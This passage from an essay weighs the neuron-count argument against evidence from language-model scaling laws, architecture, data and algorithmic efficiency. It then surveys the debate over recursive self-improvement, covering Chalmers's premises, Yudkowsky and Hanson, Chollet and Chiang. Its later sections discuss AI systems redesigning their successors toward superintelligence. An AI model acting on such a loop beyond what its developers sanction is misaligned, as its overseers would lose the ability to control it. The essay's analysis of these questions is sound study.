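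In 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked Kurzweil's use of the genome. He argued that no stretch of DNA lays out a part of the brain the way a blueprint would. Genes encode proteins and the conditions for making them, and the brain develops through interactions among proteins, cells and their surroundings. Nobody could work out the brain's structure from the DNA sequence alone.

Myers was right about development, but Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from its genome. He had used the genome only to estimate how much design information there is. Myers's point still weakens that estimate, because a genome is like a compressed file, and a full measure of the file's information includes the program that unpacks it. Unpacking a genome takes a living cell, a womb and the laws of chemistry. Much of this is similar in mice, so it probably holds little of what distinguishes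 a human brain, but an engineer with only the 25 million bytes would have to supply all of it.

### Machines that are not copies

A biological neuron may do more computation than one artificial unit, so the objection defeats line 3 of the neuron-count argument wherever engineers treat the two as equivalent. The objection doesn't show how much computation a different kind of machine would need. For example, a pocket calculator does long division faster than any person without reproducing any neurons.

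Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. A machine of any design would then need about as much computation as the brain for those tasks. This would set a minimum for matching people at them but would not limit what a larger machine could do. If the minimum were as high as 10^21 FLOP/s, reaching it would take about 2,500 computers like Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Such a system would be extremely expensive at 2020 prices and would still need the right software, but the complexity of neurons would not prevent anyone from building it or a larger one.

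## Parameters, architecture and training in artificial networks

Language models test the neuron-count argument more directly than whales or brain simulations do. Engineers know how many parts each model has, can change one feature at a time, and can measure how the change affects the model's abilities.

### Counting the parts of a language model

GPT-3 is a useful example because its dimensions are public. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list 175 billion parameters arranged in 96 layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as 12,288 numbers. The closest things to neurons are the units in the middle of each layer, which number four times as many, or 49,152. That gives

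96 × 49,152 ≈ 4.7 million units

GPT-3 has twice as many parameters as the human brain has neurons, but a parameter is more like a synapse. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives a round figure of 100 trillion for the brain's connections, and GPT-3 has less than 0.2 per cent as many parameters. It has 4.7 million units, about five times the number of neurons in a honeybee and far fewer than in a mouse. Yet it wrote news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones.

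DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. As a mixture-of-experts model, it divides most layers into many small blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each have 257 experts of 2,048 units, and the other three each have a single block of 18,432 units.

58 × 257 × 2,048 + 3 × 18,432 ≈ 30.6 million units

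For each token, the model uses nine experts per layer, so only about 1.1 million units do any work.

| | Parameters or synapses | Units or neurons | Units used for one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 30.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Human brain | 180 to 320 trillion | 86 billion | – |

DeepSeek-V3 is a much better model than GPT-3, although it uses less than a quarter as many units at a time. The unit counts also leave out attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. Attention accounts for about a third of GPT-3's parameters and has no obvious equivalent of a neuron.

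### How much size helps

Among networks of the same design, larger ones perform better. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. Performance rose fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, and the larger versions learned more from examples in the prompt. This supports the premise that more neurons produce more intelligence if everything else stays the same.

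To find out how size compares with other ways of spending a computing budget, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the results to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token. If the network gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and L is the average over all tokens. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. E is the part of the loss that no network can remove, because a writer could often have chosen any of several words. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited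 training data.

A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the data cuts the third term by about 18 per cent. Each further doubling requires adding twice as many parameters or twice as much data as the one before, and reduces the loss by less.

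Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the network's size has to halve its training data. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. With their constants, the formula gives:

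| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

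With these constants, even an infinitely large network couldn't have beaten Chinchilla using Gopher's training data. But with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from the same experiments in 2024, a network would need about two trillion parameters, some thirty times as many as Chinchilla has, to match it on Gopher's data.

Developers had built such large networks partly because of research at OpenAI. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly three. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length,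 which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for each parameter, and this became a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with the compute budget C:

best D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays the same as the budget grows. With the 2022 values, the ratio rises by only about a quarter when the budget grows tenfold.

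### What has changed since Chinchilla

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects to answer billions of questions can save money by training a smaller network for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now do this deliberately, so a model's size depends partly on how many customers its developer expects to serve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that leading models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, which would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

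Reinforcement learning has become much more important too. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning adds no parameters, but Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to it.

Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, because they write out long intermediate steps and run the same parameters once for every token. This makes them much more expensive to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a network learns to predict text.

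Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train. Although gpt-oss-20b has less than an eighth of GPT-3's parameters, it does substantially better on MMLU.

However, some of a small model's ability can come from a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a small network to reproduce the output of a large one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

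### The case for a different architecture

Some researchers think no amount of scaling will bring the current design to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the physical world behaves. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an architecture built around a world model. This component would predict the important results of an action rather than every visual detail, so the system could compare plans before acting.

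In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that networks learn patterns that often fail outside the range of their training examples. An ordinary program for reversing a list works on a list of any length, but a network trained on short lists may fail on long ones. Marcus recommends combining networks with explicit symbols and rules. Language models that write and run programs now do this to some extent, so their successes are partly evidence for his view.

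François Chollet, a software engineer who has also argued against an intelligence explosion, objects to the way developers measure progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that with enough examples, they can train a system to almost any level of skill at a task. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a network that needs a million games to play well is less intelligent than a person who needs a hundred, even if the network beats the person.

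Some neuroscientists want artificial networks to borrow more from the brain. Quanta Magazine reports preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's team, which found that networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. An earlier success is the convolutional network, which recognises objects in images and is based on research on the visual cortex of cats. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share weights. Connecting every pixel of a one-megapixel black-and-white image to 1,000 ordinary units takes a billion weights, while 1,000 convolutional filters of three pixels by three need only 9,000.

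### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but they later lost to colleagues who used general methods, mainly search and learning, and ran them on faster computers. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Design still matters in his account, since he recommends designs that keep improving as computers do.

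Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, said in 2023 that language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. His comparison goes against the neuron-count argument, because if a hundredth of the connections can hold more knowledge, a machine could surpass people at least in knowledge long before it had as many connections as a brain.

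The inference about the learning algorithm is less secure, because language models also train on far more text than people read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about ten billion words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. A model could know more than a person because it trained on more text, and people still seem to learn language from much less. People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so the gap in data is smaller than the word counts suggest.

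Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts part of each view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a second age of research starting in 2026.

### Testing design at different scales

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To measure the effect of better design, Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions had produced that gain.

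The researchers first varied the components of a small model one at a time, including the function that determines each unit's output and the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training. Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older architecture, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with estimates from other research for changes the team hadn't tested, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

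The team then compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of sizes. An LSTM, the older design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy level of loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, but improvements to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size the team tested.

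A small difference in how fast two methods improve can produce a very large gap. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−p) for the old method and as C^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p. The old method then needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match the new one, so the gain in efficiency, f, grows with compute:

f ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If p is 0.08 and q is 0.10, f grows as C^0.25. Increasing the budget 10,000-fold would then make the new method's advantage ten times larger, without any further inventions.

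Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training budgets of 2023. They attributed a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to Chinchilla's rebalancing of size and data, and 2.6 to everything else, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two factors account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budgets were about 100,000 times larger than those of the biggest LSTM experiments. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's February 2026 article gives a total of more than 20,000 from the same study, at a somewhat larger compute budget than the one behind the current figure of 3,360. The general pattern is more believable than either number.

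If the pattern holds, an LSTM trained with 2023's computing power would have been hundreds of times less efficient than a transformer, which seriously weakens the view that size alone will produce intelligence. But most of the transformer's advantage would never have appeared if developers had kept training small models, so scale matters too. The experiments measured text prediction, which LeCun and Chollet doubt is the right measure, so they don't settle whether transformers can reach human-level intelligence.

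### Better data

Training data, which the neuron-count argument leaves out, may matter more than either architecture or size. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han tested a version of this claim by combining seven training recipes published from 2019 to 2025 with seven public collections of text from the same period. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

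Training was 12 times more efficient with the newest data than with the oldest, but only 3.7 times more efficient with the newest recipe than with the oldest. The two improvements were mostly independent. The oldest data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The newest data comes from much more of the web, and a trained classifier picks out text likely to improve a model.

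Patel and Han don't conclude that research on models was unimportant. Many of its products, such as methods that keep training stable, let developers use far more compute, even though they don't make small training runs more efficient. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering of training text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn something useful even from poor text.

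### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Estimates of the annual gain in efficiency vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to frontier budgets, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Matching GPT-2's loss | The 700-fold gain from 2019 to 2026 | 2.5× |
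| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× (range 1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI's Anson Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10× (range 2 to 50) |

Ho calls much of the evidence "pretty shoddy", largely because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. One common method is to look for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million, in a year, which is implausible.

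His own estimate of a tenfold annual gain also seems odd to him. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs aren't that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain this, though neither seems to him to explain all of it.

Scale-dependence also makes the rate hard to interpret. Suppose developers double efficiency by adding mixture-of-experts layers, and after that only train larger models. Their efficiency stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, but relative to an LSTM it grows by about 63 per cent a year on Gundlach and colleagues' figures. A high measured rate therefore doesn't show that researchers are still finding better algorithms.

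### Small networks and the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters. The model drafts an answer and then improves it by repeatedly running it through the same small network. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test and 8 per cent in the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, a language model almost 100,000 times as large, solved about 16 per cent and 1 per cent.

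ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, analysed an earlier model of this kind, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Its developers had emphasised its brain-inspired arrangement of a slow module and a fast one, but the score barely changed when ARC Prize replaced both with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Repeatedly refining the answer made much more difference, as did training on many altered copies of the puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles.

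The result is good evidence that a small network can beat a much larger one at a particular kind of task, but not that seven million parameters are enough for general intelligence. The tiny models can't hold a conversation or write a program, and language models use many of their parameters to store knowledge that the puzzles don't require.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small games whose rules the player has to discover. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two versions of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard version and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model has in view. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's size. A weaker model might have gained much less, so the comparison doesn't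 show that the harness alone supplied the ability.

### What this means for self-improvement

The importance of architecture and training defeats the neuron-count argument but can strengthen Good's argument. People often cite it to dismiss fears about superhuman machines, but if better software alone can greatly raise a system's abilities, an AI that is good at writing software could improve its successors without waiting for larger computers. A harness is ordinary code, which current models can already write. Patel and Han also report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many improvements to data by training models on different versions and comparing the results.

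Scale-dependent gains would weaken this version of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple models, in which C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so better algorithms help by the same factor at any level of compute. Their extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100 in both models. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases it to 10,000 in the first model but leaves it at 100 in the second. In the second model, an AI that only improved algorithms would soon stop making progress unless someone also gave it more computing power. It might not even recognise its best ideas, since the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments.

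Scale-dependence doesn't support the neuron-count argument, because the scale in question is training compute, which a developer can increase by using more data without adding units to the network.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply in defense of recursive self-improvement. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they or an AI would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

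Patel and Han's results suggest roughly how fast software can improve without more compute. On small training runs, public methods and data became about 15 times more efficient in six years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-fifths as fast as the standard estimate of threefold a year. Their sample left out reinforcement learning, synthetic data and whatever companies keep secret, and few of the methods came from people trying to get the most out of small runs. A determined effort might make faster progress, but much of the gain came from choosing better text from the same web pages, and gains of that kind can't continue indefinitely.

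## The self-improvement argument and its critics

Good's argument requires software improvements to continue from one machine to the next, and he gave no reason to believe that they would. For decades, people debated the question mostly on internet forums and in popular books. Then the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out premise by premise, which makes it easier to see what each critic denies.

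### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
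3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on dates like Kurzweil's. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

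Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise. One reason he gives is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

Line 2, the extension premise, depends on whether people first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at it wouldn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Progress in language models has so far supported his view of machine learning, although nobody can be sure that the same methods will keep working past the human level.

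Line 3, the amplification premise, contains Good's loop. Suppose people build a machine 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. To continue the series, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The new machine can then build one 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, and so on. After n generations,

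intelligence = 1.1^n × human intelligence

If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches it in 49 generations. The thesis needs to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for about that many generations.

Chalmers considered the thesis the most crucial assumption because nearly everything else in this part of the argument follows from definitions. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

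### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the amplification premise. How much they matter depends on how fast the returns diminish:

| Gain in each generation | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | A hundredfold after 49 generations, with no limit |
| 10 per cent at first, then each gain 5 per cent smaller than the last | Never more than about sevenfold |
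| 10 per cent at first, then each gain half the last | Never more than about 21 per cent |

The proportionality thesis is false in both the second and third rows. In the third, self-improvement barely matters. In the second, it ends with machines seven times as intelligent as their makers. These would fall short of Chalmers's superintelligence but still be far more intelligent than people. Some conclusions drawn from the thesis could therefore be true even if it is false.

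The table also leaves out how long a generation takes. Chalmers treats speed separately and quotes an argument from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are computer programs, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the series long before then. Yudkowsky later labelled the essay obsolete.

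Chalmers's evidence for proportional gains is weak. He points out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, so a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and couldn't have done his work, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis without support, but they don't show that it is false.

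The word "proportional" is also a problem, because it makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but by comparison with people, and it assumes that a measure of intelligence exists.

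Chalmers offers a way around this. The argument needs only an ability that makes a system better at building systems with that same ability, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about. Programming might be the self-amplifying ability, and scientific reasoning might improve along with it. He also notes that the loop could start with a system below the human level if it were good enough at improving AI. AI companies now describe something close to this. This version depends more on the link between abilities, though, because a system could become a superb programmer without becoming much better at science or politics.

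### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, two years before Chalmers's paper, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the self-improvement loop on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky treats thinking as an investment. A system can spend some of its thinking on becoming a better thinker and then reinvest the extra ability. According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or go "FOOM" when applied to itself, and progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely. The reasoning is that if each unit of improvement leads to less than one further unit, the process dies out, and if it leads to more than one,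 the process grows explosively. Steady progress needs a ratio very close to one.

This argument depends on a fixed return, but the return can change as the system improves and the remaining problems get harder. It also depends on the supply of computers and experiments. Many sciences have advanced at a fairly even pace for decades while the number of researchers grew and the problems got harder. Opposing trends like these can keep a process near the boundary for a long time.

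Yudkowsky restated his case in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *New report*, the post announcing it, summarizes one of its arguments. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection wouldn't have kept enlarging the brains of human ancestors unless extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that the brain's wiring was improving, so each addition achieved more. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns between apes and humans. It isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement, because no ancestor redesigned its own brain, and natural selection favors surviving offspring, not skill at design.

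Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Such bursts of mutual improvement happen, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

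Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. He had foreseen the most important technology of his time and had years to exploit his lead, yet his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as the view that AI would transform the world gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did.

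Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but the engineer who thinks of the next invention is the same as before. If the product is itself the engineer, improving it directly improves the part of the process that produces ideas.

Hanson's argument concerns amplification inside a single project, not whether machines will surpass people. It implies a slower and more widely shared rise. Part of the argument might not apply to a company with a million AI researchers, because it would have its own community of toolmakers. The company would still need to learn from users and would struggle to keep every insight secret.

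The history of language models partly supports both sides. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and training data account for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023, which looks more like a few key insights than thousands of small ones. But Google researchers published the transformer, and their competitors built on it. Improvements in training data also fit Hanson's description better, and Patel and Han found that in small models these mattered more than improved recipes.

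### Minds without bodies or cultures

In 2017 François Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted it at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year.

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A human brain also needs a culture, since children who grow up in the wild don't learn to speak or think as other people do. If mind, body and surroundings have to develop together, nobody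 can raise intelligence by tuning the brain alone.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts all possible worlds equally, including worlds without any patterns, while the real one is full of them. He used a coin to show how one method can be more general than another. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives

probability of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67 per cent chance of heads on the next throw. A rule that always gave 73 per cent would be perfect for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time and bad for most others. Laplace's rule would do almost as well with that coin after a couple of hundred throws, and it would also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still, and would soon notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while Laplace's rule would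 keep giving about 50 per cent. None of these methods works in every conceivable world, but some work in many more real situations than others.

He granted that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings. But it doesn't follow that the mind needs a lot of experience, or that gathering it takes decades. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself.

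The theorem is irrelevant here for the reason Yudkowsky gives. Chollet's description of AI as confined to "extremely narrow tasks" was fair in 2017 but no longer is, because a single language model can now write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects. AI research mostly requires text, code and computers, which models can already use, so his point about bodies does little to weaken the extension premise.

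The part of the critics' argument that holds up is that an AI's improvement depends on its surroundings. AlphaGo Zero could learn so quickly because a computer can play out a game of Go quickly and at almost no cost, and can always determine who won. To find out whether a new architecture works, an AI has to train a network, which takes time and money. This slows improvement but doesn't make it impossible. Adding more AI researchers doesn't remove the constraint, because they share the same computers.

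Chollet also argued that if intelligence conferred great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the major outstanding problems, and they haven't. Yudkowsky responded that all human brains have nearly the same design. Nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times the usual size or ten thousand times as fast, so differences among people are weak evidence about minds outside the human range. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, yet humans reached the Moon. This is a good answer to an argument for a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what a machine above the human range could do.

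### Science at a steady pace

Chollet's other main argument is that self-improving systems are already everywhere and none of them improves explosively. Better manufacturing robots help make even better ones, and scientific knowledge helps scientists learn more. Yet physics, he wrote, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950, although far more people and money went into it. As a field grows, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and spend more effort on communicating. Even if one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks.

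Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had recently advanced at a steady pace, but he blamed human institutions. People also have to learn everything from scratch in each generation, while a program can copy what another program knows. He rejected the more general claim that such systems never grow exponentially, because the world economy has grown exponentially. He also disputed the claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers.

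World output refutes Chollet's general rule, but it is a poor model for a closed loop because workers, machines and natural resources all grew along with knowledge. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 is only a guess, but he already concedes something to Chollet by assuming that 95 per cent of the extra thinking speed is wasted.

This objection attacks the amplification premise, and its evidence concerns the pace of progress. Steady progress from growing resources means that each advance requires more resources than the one before. AI researchers could help by expanding the workforce much faster than any human profession can grow. They could also spend less effort on training and communication, though they would still have to coordinate with one another.

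### Teachers and compilers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the New Yorker in March 2021. He argued that no person has ever made another person more intelligent than either of them was, and he asked why we should expect someone with an IQ of 300 to know how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350.

A blog post in reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects to the size of the step. Going from 300 to 301 seems easier to imagine, and fifty such steps would cover the same distance. This doesn't settle the matter, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little, as the table of shrinking gains shows. Chalmers's distinction between methods is a better answer. People can't rewrite their brains, and raising a child isn't an extendible method, but developers can change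 a program's code, retrain it and test the result within weeks. Our failure to make cleverer people is therefore weak evidence about how far programs can improve programs.

Chiang's comparison with compilers is harder to dismiss, because a compiler really is a program that can improve itself. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can carry out. An optimising compiler looks for a translation that runs faster. Since a compiler is a program too, it can translate its own code:

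1. Programmers write a new compiler that produces fast programs, and translate it with an old one that produces slow programs. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly.
2. They translate the new compiler again, this time with itself. It now produces the same fast programs and also runs fast.
3. They repeat the second step. The result is identical, and nothing improves.

The loop stops after one round, or "flatlines" in Yudkowsky's terms, because it makes the compiler faster without changing how it works. Further improvement requires somebody to supply a new idea for optimising code.

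The compiler example refutes the idea that a program will keep improving merely because it can work on itself, but it doesn't show that every such program must stop. The compiler doesn't change its method of optimisation, whereas an AI might invent a new one, or a new training method. The proportionality thesis was supposed to establish how often an AI could do this. Running a thousand copies of the compiler wouldn't help, because they would all produce the same translation, but a thousand AI researchers might help if they tried different things.

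### Individuals and civilisations

Chollet and Chiang also agree that advanced technology is built by civilisation, with its books, laboratories and division of labour, rather than by individuals, and that no single human could build an AI from nothing. Chiang concludes that recursive self-improvement does take place, but in civilisation as a whole. He compares a human-level AI running a hundred times faster for a year to an average person locked in a room for a century with one programming task. We shouldn't expect that person to produce much. Even *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post that disputes Chiang's conclusion, mostly agrees with him about civilisation.

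This exposes the gap in line 3 of Good's argument, which moves from outperforming any one person to outperforming the many people who built the machine. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that a single mind can sometimes beat a crowd. In the chess game Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. But that was one game, and chess suits a single deep thinker better than building a data centre does.

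A better reply is that an AI need not work alone. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, give them different tasks and let them read one another's results. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the word "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Such a group would have the books and the division of labour from the start, and would get the rest of civilisation's knowledge from its training data.

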